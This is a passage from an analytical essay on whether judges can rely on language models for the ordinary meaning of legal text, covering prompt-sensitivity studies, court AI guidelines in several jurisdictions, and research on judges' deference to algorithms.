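*Generative Misinterpretation* calls this problem an "epistemic gap" and illustrates it with a survey that asks people eating breakfast cereal how hot the sun is. The survey measures only what people believe about the sun, no matter how many people it includes.

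Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that after its first stage of training, a model only continues text. If someone types "What is landscaping?", it may continue with "What is hiking?" Companies then train it to answer politely and helpfully, using examples from a fairly small group of researchers and contractors, and increasingly from other models. Curl and colleagues think this second stage explains why ChatGPT used "delve" more than most Americans do, since many of the contractors came from Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in business English. This example is harmless, but it shows that training can move a model's English away from ordinary usage without anyone intending it, and a company could also steer the answers on purpose.

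### Asking in different words

Newsom defended the variation among his thirty answers by comparing it to a street poll, where people asked what "physically restrained" means would also word their answers differently but share a common core. The comparison does not quite work, because much of the variation comes from randomness added by the temperature setting. Getting ten answers from one model is therefore more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people.

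Repeating one question also cannot show whether a different wording would have changed the answer. Scher tested this with eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided between January 2023 and January 2025. For each case, he had Claude write 100 versions of a question about the disputed text, and he put them to GPT-4 Turbo. The model had to reply with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Scher recorded the five numbers it was most likely to give and averaged them, weighted by their probabilities. If it was 80% likely to reply 100 and 20% likely to reply 50, the score for that version was 90. He classified the text as clear if the average was near either end of the scale, and as ambiguous if it was nearer the middle.

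| Case | Disputed words | Court's majority | Model's average score | Scher's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | 66.07 | Agrees |
| *Gonzales* | "function or duty" | Clear | Almost 100 | Agrees |
| *Leuthauser* | "investigative or law enforcement officer" | Clear | 31.71 | Differs |
| *M&T Farms* | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | 98.47 | Differs |
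| *Toledo* | "charged with" | Clear | 43.12 | Differs |
| *Paulson* | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Clear | Nearly always "yes" | Agrees |
| *Scheu* | "abduct" | Clear | 99.46 | Agrees |
| *Trumbull* | "large capacity magazine" | Ambiguous | 100 | Differs |

The model differed from the court in four of the eight cases. The averages also don't show how much the answer could depend on the wording of the question. In *Leuthauser*, which was about whether airport security screeners count as law enforcement officers, most scores were close to 0, 50 or 100, so some wordings produced a confident yes and others a confident no. A judge who tried only one wording would not have seen this disagreement.

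The sensitivity to wording is a more useful finding than the 50% figure. A yes-or-no question about how a phrase applies does not test whether the phrase is ambiguous. In *Trumbull*, the model answered with certainty that a pistol loaded with 17 rounds can take a large capacity magazine. The court thought "large" was ambiguous and deferred to an official definition of more than 15 rounds, which also covers that pistol. Scher counts this as a disagreement, but he counts *Paulson* as an agreement because the court and the model both treated the text as clear, although they read it in opposite ways. In *Toledo*, the judges had the whole extradition treaty and similar ones to compare, while the prompt Scher prints contains only two words of the treaty.

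Eight cases are also too few to estimate the rate of disagreement. Even if Scher had picked them at random, four disagreements out of eight would be compatible with a true rate between about 16% and 84%. The judges split over ambiguity in three of the eight, so another panel might also have disagreed with several of these rulings. GPT-4 Turbo was already old when Scher published, so the result is weak evidence about the models judges use in late 2026.

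Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, putting 138 insurance disputes to 15 models and asking nine versions of the same question about each. In one dispute, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in Steve's car, and the model must decide whether this is an "accessory" that his policy covers. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine versions. Asking one Llama model "do you agree" that the loss is not covered, instead of that it is covered, changed the share of answers in favour of coverage by 46 percentage points.

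These figures make the best model, GPT-4, look worse than it was. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some versions would confuse people too, such as the one about whether they disagree that John is not covered. The other models were small or had little of the later training that companies give their commercial products, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. The researchers chose such models to test the claim that training on a great deal of text is enough. They found good evidence against it, but a judge using a current commercial product needs results from a newer test.

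The law professor Jonathan Choi tested GPT-4o on more than 2,000 rewordings of one legal question. Scher reports that the model sometimes gave opposite answers with complete confidence. Choi also put the same questions to eight models and found almost no agreement among them. Their agreement score was 0.051, compared with 0.285 among 1,007 people. The human score is also low, so people often disagree about these questions, but they agreed with each other much more than the models did.

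This seems to conflict with *Deleon*, where three models gave nearly the same definition. Models may agree on definitions, which appear often in their training data, but disagree about whether a definition covers an unusual case. If so, they agree where courts least need help, because parties seldom litigate the central meaning of a word.

### Comparing models with ordinary readers

A model that was sensitive to wording could still be helpful if its answers to plain questions matched what most people think. Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with more than 1,300 American readers, about thirty for each insurance dispute. GPT-4 did best when given the simplest wording. Its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many readers thought the loss was covered. They also predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing "covered" every time. The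 83% slightly overstates its accuracy, since the researchers used the readers' answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. In one dispute about water damage, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of readers did.

An earlier and more favourable study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT which objects are vehicles under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *Judge AI* (2026) says GPT's answers matched people's reasonably well. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the researchers tried a series of prompts before finding one that worked, and that even this one matched the surveys well for trucks, cars, buses and mopeds but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars. The prompt therefore did well on objects like trucks, which courts can classify without help.

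*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) is newer and covers more models, but it studies what is reasonable rather than what words mean. It asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models and half the people were asked for a reasonable amount, and the other half of the people for an ideal one. The models' answers were mostly within the human range, but they were more uniform than people's, more favourable to governments and corporations, and closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The paper calls for more research to confirm these patterns. If the same leanings affect definitions, they could matter in a dispute like Snell's, where one side is a company.

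The uniformity is a problem in itself. Suppose 60% of people would call the trampoline landscaping. A model that answers yes every time matches the majority but doesn't show the disagreement. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, so that disagreement could decide the case. Scher similarly warns that a model may make a text look clear when it is not. Bard's reply that there was no right or wrong answer may have been the most useful one Newsom received.

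The strongest recent evidence for the models comes from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and models to work out what it had been. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and practising lawyers were right 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time, and their answers stayed consistent across different models and prompts. Because the parties had written and signed the missing term, the study had an agreed right answer to check against. Critics had argued that there is no such answer, and so nobody can test a model's interpretations.

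This impressive result makes it harder to dismiss models as unreliable readers of legal documents in general, but it does not settle whether they can accurately report what the public means by a word. The models had a whole contract from which to recover what two parties had agreed. A judge who wants to know what "landscaping" means to most Americans has no signed contract to check the model's answer against. The models were also right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual term, though this still beat every group of people.

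### Are dictionaries any better?

Newsom answers many of the objections by pointing out that dictionaries have the same faults. Editors at Merriam-Webster read a selection of published writing, mark new uses and decide which to include, so they too may miss the speech of people who publish little. Judges can pick the dictionary that suits them, and they rarely explain their choice. Surveys have found that dictionary definitions do not always match how ordinary people understand the words. Newsom is right that anyone who rejects models because their sources are unrepresentative, or because a judge can shop around for an answer, should worry about dictionaries too.

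Another weakness of dictionaries is that they mostly define single words, while a phrase can mean something its parts do not. The entries for "white" and "noise" don't explain what "white noise" is. A model can interpret the whole phrase. It can also tell that "passed out" means "distributed" in "the teacher passed out the homework" and "fainted" in "the teacher passed out on the floor".

Other objections apply mainly to models. A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so a judge can keep rewording a prompt until she likes the answer. A dictionary entry stays the same, and there are only so many dictionaries to consult. Newsom proposes that judges publish their prompts and the answers, try several wordings and ask more than one model. He followed much of this advice in *Deleon*, and it helps. But the reader still has to trust that the judge reported every attempt, and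 a second model is a weak check if both learned the same definition from Wikipedia.

No one can reliably repeat the query, either. A reader can open the eleventh edition of *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* to page 699 and see what Newsom saw. But Google had replaced Bard by the time he published his opinion in *Snell*, and he identified the other program only as ChatGPT, without a version. A court could largely solve this by keeping its own copy of an openly published model and setting the temperature to zero. It would still have to decide which model to keep and what to ask it. Pruss and Allen argue that models draw attention to such discretionary choices in interpretation rather than removing them.

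Curl and colleagues think the dictionary comparison fails for another reason. A judge who uses a dictionary has to apply the definition to Snell's trampoline herself, but a model will do that for her, and she may defer to it more as a result. This is a good argument against Newsom's second question in *Snell*. It is much weaker against his first, because a judge who gets a general definition from a model still has to apply it, as she would with a dictionary entry.

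In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) concludes that practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now, but expects it to become more common anyway. Judges can avoid most of these problems by using a model to collect historical sources instead of asking it what a word means. Curl and colleagues, who reject models as a source of ordinary meaning, accept that they can be excellent at this. Courts usually give a statute's words the meaning they had when the legislature adopted it, and in 2024 Newsom knew of no way to limit a chatbot's answer to a particular period. A judge interpreting a law from 1964 could instead ask a model to find newspaper articles, catalogues and advertisements from that time that use the disputed word. She could then read them herself and quote them in her opinion, where the parties could check them as easily as a dictionary entry.

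## What have courts told their judges?

Courts and judicial councils in many countries have published guidance for judges who use language models. Nearly all agree that a judge must not let a model decide a case. They disagree about lesser tasks, such as researching the law, summarising testimony or proofreading a judgment, and some forbid what others recommend.

### Keeping models away from reasoning and evidence

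Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, announced joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in September 2026. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) attributes some of the urgency to a press report that a Quebec decision had cited nonexistent cases. In the official text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the four chief judges advise against using generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence or write the analysis in a judgment.

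The chief judges let judges use models for a few tasks, under strict conditions. A judge may have a model correct or translate text she has written, unless it is a draft judgment. She may also have it build a chronology from events she has already identified, find information in a particular document, or describe what a witness said. A model may help with "descriptive" selection, which reproduces what someone said in a way the judge can check, but not with "normative" selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible.

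This distinction is hard to maintain. A one-page summary of a forty-page statement leaves out most of it, and choosing what to leave out means judging what is relevant, even if the model is prompted only for a description.

The conditions also remove much of the benefit. Suppose a judge wants a summary of an engineer's report. She has to take out confidential and identifying details, look for hidden instructions that could steer the tool, and make sure the tool's provider cannot train its models on what she enters. Then she has to check the whole summary against the report, which takes as long as reading the report itself. The chief judges concede that checking can cancel out the efficiency gains.

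Quebec's judicial AI guidelines include permitted tasks and an optional eight-step checklist. In one step, the judge checks whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), is therefore a little unfair when he complains that the courts list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. But the guidelines name no tool and give no sample prompts, so a judge who wants to use a model well will learn little from them.

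The chief judges may relax their position, because they wrote the guidelines for a period when Quebec's courts have no approved tool. The province's Superior Court already tested AI agents with 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of its bench, between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) gives the evaluation.

Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are federally appointed, so they also have guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council to follow. The council replaced its 2024 guidelines in October 2026. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) reports that the council permits summaries that the judge then checks, chronologies of undisputed facts, and improvements to the form of a judge's own text. It allows some riskier uses if the judge independently verifies the results: finding inconsistencies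 in the evidence, identifying the usual range of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. It prohibits using AI to settle questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, or decide guilt or a sentence.

The two sets of guidelines conflict in places. The council's guidelines allow a Superior Court judge to ask a model whether a witness contradicted himself, but Quebec's checklist advises against asking a model to assess consistency. The council also bars judges from putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, so a judge probably can't ask the question under either set until Quebec's courts have an approved tool.

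In *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, the state's chief justice (Bell, 2024) tells judges not to use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence, or edit or proofread a draft judgment. They may use it for secondary legal research if they check the results for accuracy, completeness and currency, but not as a substitute for their own research by traditional methods. The guidelines were still current in March 2026, when UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) listed them and marked only a related practice note as under review.

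Forbidding proofreading while allowing research makes more sense as a way of keeping judgments secret until the court issues them than as a way of preventing wrong results, since a missed precedent is much more likely to change a result than a corrected comma. A draft typed into a public chatbot could leak, while a general question about limitation periods reveals very little.

In the neighbouring state of Victoria, the Supreme Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) protects confidentiality by limiting judges and staff to court-approved tools for work on cases. Judges may use these tools for proofreading, legal research, summaries and chronologies, but they may not use generative AI for decision-making. The court also warns that these aids do not replace reading or listening to the evidence.

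### Research and drafting with human checks

American guidance is generally more permissive. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), five judges and a computer science professor give one of the most detailed lists of acceptable uses. They accept AI for legal research, timelines, editing draft opinions, and summaries of briefs and depositions. They would also let a judge use it to check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant authority. For drafting, they mention only routine administrative orders and standard notices. The list represents the views of its six authors and is not binding.

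Dixon and colleagues approve a research tool only if its makers trained it on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. That condition does not quite fit current products, which search a database when the judge asks a question. A judge would learn more by asking what the database contains and how often the publisher updates it.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts gave federal judges interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described it to Senator Charles Grassley that October. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, cautions them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that they independently verify everything a tool produces. It leaves much of the detail to individual courts and encourages them to write their own policies.

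Several states have gone further and adopted rules of their own. New York's interim policy of October 2025 requires judges and staff to complete training, use only approved products, and keep confidential material out of systems the courts don't control. In California, a binding rule has since September 2025 required any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it, but that policy covers judges only for tasks other than judging, such as administration. A separate standard covers judging, but it is advisory, perhaps because the state's Judicial Council was reluctant to interfere with judges' independence.

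Pennsylvania's Supreme Court issued its policy as an order, which requires users to review what an AI tool produces and makes them responsible for its accuracy. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board says judges have an ethical obligation to understand generative AI even if they never use it, because lawyers and litigants will. The board also recommends that chambers track their own use.

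The board makes one misleading claim, that generative AI tools continuously learn from what people enter. A model does not normally change while a judge is using it, although the company may train later versions on her prompts. Confidentiality therefore depends on the contract and the settings, both of which a court can check.

Since 1 September 2026, a comment to Arizona's Rule 2.5 has defined judicial competence to include "the use of, and knowledge of the benefits and risks associated with," relevant technology. In *Judges, Judicial Ethics, and AI*, the law professor Hoeflich (2025) doubts that a special rule was necessary, since Michigan and West Virginia already treat technical skill as part of ordinary competence. The words "the use of" could suggest that a competent judge has to use AI, though the comment may only mean using it properly. Rhode Island and Pennsylvania explicitly impose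 no duty to use AI.

The guidance for England and Wales, revised in October 2025, is nearly the opposite of what judges in Sydney are told. It advises that AI may be useful for summarising long documents and for administrative work, but does not recommend it for legal research or legal analysis. It accepts that a chatbot may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that an earlier revision introduced judges' Copilot accounts. McNall used Copilot for summaries but not research in his tax ruling, which fits this advice well.

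### RechtspraakGPT and the EU AI Act

The Dutch Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and court clerks to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar commercial chatbots, and the judiciary has built its own. Jan-Willem van den Hurk, an appeals judge, and Roel Klaar, a legal adviser at the judiciary's cybercrime centre, describe the ban and the in-house chatbot in *Generatieve AI als onderzoekstool binnen de rechtspraak(?)* (2026). A judge who put the Gelderland court's question about solar panels to a commercial chatbot today would break the ban.

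In December 2025 the judiciary released RechtspraakGPT, which rewrites, structures and summarises text. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ends in mid-2024, and it cannot search the web.

However, judges may not use RechtspraakGPT on individual cases either. Two court lawyers, Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), explain in *AI en rechtspraak* that the ban covers analysing the parties' documents, weighing evidence, predicting outcomes and drafting judgments. They think a judge may still use the tool to summarise published case law or write general passages in plain language. In practice, the Dutch rules are stricter than Quebec's, even though the Dutch courts have an approved tool and Quebec's do not.

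The reason is the EU AI Act, which classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. One category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to particular facts. The Act allows such systems but imposes requirements on them, including risk management, transparency and human oversight, and its recitals state that the final decision must remain a human activity. The category excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments before publication. RechtspraakGPT does not yet meet the high-risk requirements, and Beekhof and de Kluiver report that meeting them will probably take at least five more years.

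Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Dutch judiciary applied the limit to itself before either date.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so general chatbots are hard to classify. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for courts, so a judge who asks it about a case is not obviously using a high-risk system. But if an organisation gives a general system a high-risk purpose, the Act can treat that organisation as the system's provider, with the duties of a manufacturer. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research could therefore take on duties it is poorly equipped to perform.

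Some people inside the Dutch courts would like to do more. Van den Hurk and Klaar discuss criminal files of more than a thousand pages, in which a model could list every telephone or account connected with more than one person. They would accept such help if the judges first read the file and form a provisional analysis. The judges should then use a model, preferably a different one, to generate a counterargument to each lead, and those who follow the lead should explain to their colleagues why they reject the counterargument. Van den Hurk and Klaar also advise against words such as "intent" or "unreasonable" in prompts, because the model will tend to select facts that fit them. Their proposal contains more practical advice than most official guidance, but it is not Dutch policy.

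Colombia's Constitutional Court set a similar limit in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the ruling on Padilla's use of ChatGPT. It based the limit on the constitutional right to due process, which includes a hearing before a proper judge. The court accepted AI for administrative work and for help with editing or summarising text, but not to replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence or deciding cases. It set out criteria for judges that include transparency, privacy and verification, and it ordered the body that runs Colombia's courts to publish guidance, which it did in December 2024.

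### The guidance compared

| Guidance | Tasks allowed | Tools and confidentiality | Checking | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Language help, chronologies, descriptive summaries, searching a given document | No approved tool yet; no draft judgments, case notes or identifying data | Everything, against the source | Recommendations |
| Canadian Judicial Council | Summaries, organising, editing; some analysis of evidence | Court documents only in the court's own tools | Independent verification of riskier uses | Guidelines |
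| New South Wales | Secondary legal research | No part of a draft judgment in any tool | Accuracy, completeness, currency | Guidelines |
| Victoria | Research, summaries, chronologies, proofreading | Approved tools only for case work | Judges still read or hear the evidence | Court guidelines in mandatory terms |
| US federal courts | Use and experiments, short of core judicial functions | Largely left to each court | Independent verification | Interim guidance |
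| New York | Work with approved products, after training | No confidential material outside the courts' systems | Users review the output | Binding policy |
| Pennsylvania | Certain work, such as preliminary research and drafting | The court's policy sets the tools and permitted inputs | Human review | Court order, plus advisory ethics guidance |
| California | No fixed list for judging | No confidential material in public systems | Reasonable steps to verify | Advisory for judging, binding for other work |
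| Rhode Island | Research and summaries; drafting with "extreme caution" | No list of tools | Review for errors and outside information | Advisory |
| Dixon and colleagues | Research, summaries, timelines, editing, routine orders | Confidential material only in tools that protect it | A human verifies everything | None |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administration; research not recommended | Copilot Chat in judicial accounts; nothing private in public chatbots | The judge checks accuracy | Guidance |
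| Netherlands | Text tasks outside individual cases | RechtspraakGPT only | Compulsory course; human control | Internal ban, following the AI Act |
| Colombia | Administration, editing, summaries | Privacy is one of the court's criteria | Verification | Constitutional ruling |

Most of these documents are about judges, although clerks and other staff may enter many of the prompts. Bell requires staff to tell their judge when they use generative AI for research. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks may use it.

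### Do the guidelines deal with outside advice?

The guidelines mostly address confidentiality and accuracy, the problems that have publicly embarrassed courts. But even when a judge gets a correct answer from a model without revealing confidential information, the parties may not have had a chance to respond to it.

A Pennsylvania judge could follow her ethics board's advice on AI and still break the rule against outside investigation. Suppose she is deciding how much a roofer lost while a broken wrist healed. She asks an approved model how long such injuries usually take to heal, and it answers eight weeks. Because the board advises judges to verify AI output, she looks the figure up in a medical textbook, which confirms it. The board's guidance would give her no reason to worry, but both steps were investigations of a disputed fact, which Rule 2.9(C) forbids. Verification makes a model's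 legal research safer, but verifying the facts of a case outside the record makes the breach worse.

The board omits Rule 2.9 and mentions the right to be heard only in connection with AI that lawyers and litigants use. It may have thought it obvious that the ban on investigating facts still applies, but a judge who is repeatedly told to verify could easily overlook the ban.

Dixon and colleagues warn that a judge who obtains information, analysis or advice from AI risks relying on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut. They also connect disclosure of AI use with the duty to avoid ex parte communications, but they do not explain which of the uses they approve carry this risk. Proofreading carries little, while asking a model whether a party has omitted an important precedent could produce the argument that decides the case.

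Rhode Island's Supreme Court applies Rule 2.9 most directly, in guidelines attached to *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026). The court quotes the ban on independent investigation and warns that outside information "may bleed into" a model's answers. Its example is a judge who searches online for pictures of a disputed property and receives an AI-generated description containing details that are not in the record. The court says judges should review what they receive and take "appropriate remedial steps" if outside information appears. It does not specify those steps, but the obvious one is to tell the parties what appeared and let them respond.

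That remedy works only if the judge notices the problem. Beekhof and de Kluiver give the example of a buyer who sues over a faulty car. The documents mention several visits to a garage and a telephone call to the seller for advice. A model asked to analyse them might add that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually do, although neither side has claimed it. It would look like any other fact in the summary. To catch it, the judge would have to check the answer against the file. Comparing the answer with her original question, as Rhode Island's court suggests, would not help, because the invented fact is relevant to what she asked.

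Rhode Island's court leaves open whether a judge may deliberately ask a model for legal advice. Its guidelines for lawyers, issued in the same order, let them consult a model as they would a treatise, a database like Westlaw or an outside expert. Lawyers can use all three freely, but judges can use only the first two, because Rhode Island has no exception for outside legal experts. It therefore matters a great deal for judges which of the three a model resembles, and their guidelines do not address this.

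They also set a standard that few judges could meet. Under the rule on external influences, AI-generated content must never influence "any conclusion or final decision in a case", yet judges may "consult or review" it when drafting. Judges have little reason to consult content that must not influence any of their conclusions. The court probably means that judges must not adopt a model's view without reaching their own, which would be sensible and much easier to follow.

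Quebec's chief judges deal with outside advice best. They recommend against using AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence the decision unless the parties have had the chance to debate it. The recommendation covers advice on the law as well as on facts. It also avoids the American argument about whether a program can "communicate", because it depends on what the judge learned and whether the parties could answer it. A judge following it would have shown both sides the eight-week figure before using it or, more simply, asked them for medical evidence. But because it is a recommendation, a party who discovers a breach has less to rely on than under a binding rule.

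The legal force of a court's guidance also matters to judges. A Pennsylvania judge can argue that her Supreme Court's order is the express authorisation that Rule 2.9 accepts. Rhode Island's court ruled out that argument by stating that its guidelines neither amend the judicial code nor "carry the force of law". If a disciplinary body there decided that a model's answer was a forbidden communication, a judge who had followed the guidelines could cite them as evidence of good faith, but not as legal permission.

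## Do judges defer to a model's advice?

Nearly all court guidance on language models relies on the judge to check the output. This protects the parties only if judges notice when a model is wrong. Research on pilots, doctors and other professionals gives some reason to doubt that they will, because people often accept a machine's mistakes even when they have the information to correct them. The evidence on judges is more mixed, and most of it concerns risk scores for criminal defendants.

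Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. It can lead a judge to make an error of commission, in which she follows bad advice, for example by applying a statute that the model has misdescribed. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which she misses something because the model did not mention it, such as an argument in one party's brief. Instructions to verify a model's output mostly guard against errors of commission, because what the model omitted is not in the output to be checked.

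Anchoring is a different problem. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe it as relying too much on the first piece of information a person receives, so that the final judgment is only an adjustment from that starting point. A number can anchor a judge who doesn't trust its source. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman report in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did in a laboratory experiment by Holger Spamann and colleagues. They suspect that a single answer from a chatbot could have the same effect on a judge who asks about a sentence.

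### Judges and law students with language models

The closest evidence comes from a large field experiment in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got the tool and training in how to use it, another of 180 got the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

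The judges with specific training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the tool but only the general course. Nearly 60% of all prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the point and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from the judge. If that share held for the trained judges, each would have sent about forty such prompts, despite lessons on hallucinations and the need to check sources. The logs don't record what the judges did with the replies, so some may have asked for a decision and then rejected it.

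Courts where about 20% of the judges had received the tool and the training resolved 6.3% more cases, and the number of appeals per resolved case hardly changed. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra speed did not lower the quality of decisions. This is weak evidence, because the appeal figures cover about nine months and higher courts may take years to decide whether the rulings were wrong. The figures also cover whole districts, so if trained judges decided a fifth of a district's cases and appeals against their rulings had risen by 10%, the district's appeal rate would have risen by only 2%.

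The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later one about 59% of the time for the trained judges and 42% of the time for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices in 71% of a sample, almost as often as they agreed with each other. However, a GPT model may be biased towards prose that another GPT model helped to write, and a clear opinion can still rest on a false premise. Nobody gave the judges deliberately wrong answers, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes they would catch.

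John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached a decision and then asked a model to justify it. Nielsen and colleagues quote their warning that these judges "can easily overlook errors that align with their decisions". West Virginia's judicial commission recommends the same sequence, but it may make judges less likely to notice errors in the model's reasons.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026) reports a randomised trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to synthesise legal materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, and more quickly. When all the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI, those who had used it earlier still did better. This suggests that help from a model doesn't necessarily weaken a person's own reasoning.

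In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong drafts got worse, apparently because their writers made an error of commission by letting the model's revisions replace their own careful work. Some of the decline may also be chance, since work that scores unusually well once tends to score lower the next time, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

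### Judges often override risk scores

Courts have much longer experience with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on them, most of it American. The first randomised field trial, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors that comes with a recommendation about bail. Judges who saw the score followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but this doesn't show that they deferred to it, because judges who had not seen it made similar decisions. The two groups were also about equally likely to be too lenient with people who reoffended, or too harsh with people who did not.

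The trial is good evidence that judges did not let this score decide bail. It may not show what would happen if judges saw a score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge becomes more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations when she sees them for a larger share of defendants. If that is right, a trial that provides scores in only some cases would understate their influence. Unlike the trial's null result, though, the model is a hypothesis about how judges behave rather than an empirical finding.

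Other field studies also found that judges frequently overrode the recommendations. In Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores' influence declined over time. In Kentucky, by contrast, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected part of the blame to fall on the algorithm if a released defendant reoffended. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

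Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. That is a fair reading of the research on risk scores. But a judge who often overrides an algorithm isn't necessarily checking it well, and some judges apparently reject sound advice for bad reasons. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that only a minority did better than the algorithm, about 10% according to Nielsen and colleagues. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

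### What other professionals do

People may also misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or policing, fewer than 3% of them judges. Respondents read short profiles of defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed that second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the respondent.

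They measured influence by dividing how far a respondent moved by how far away the advice was. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. In 79% of cases the weight was below 0.5, so most respondents mainly kept to their own view. Still, respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's.

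Respondents' written opinions of algorithms often did not match how they used them. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every initial forecast to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave this one no weight. So when a judge sincerely says that a model did not influence her, her statement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

In a second experiment, about issuing warrants based on facial recognition, respondents relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. But when they recommended sentences, they gave an algorithm no more weight than they gave a judge, and relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. How much these professionals rely on an algorithm seems to depend on the type of decision.

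In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a wrong answer. They gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which they labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if the score was labelled as AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. A judge reviewing a model's draft is in a similar position, although the right mark for a student's work is more definite than the right outcome of most lawsuits.

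Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Many of the ratings may be obviously right, so the low rate of disagreement does not prove deference. But the officials see the program's rating first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to form their own view. A judge setting bail has the defendant, the lawyers and the file in front of her and must make the decision herself, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

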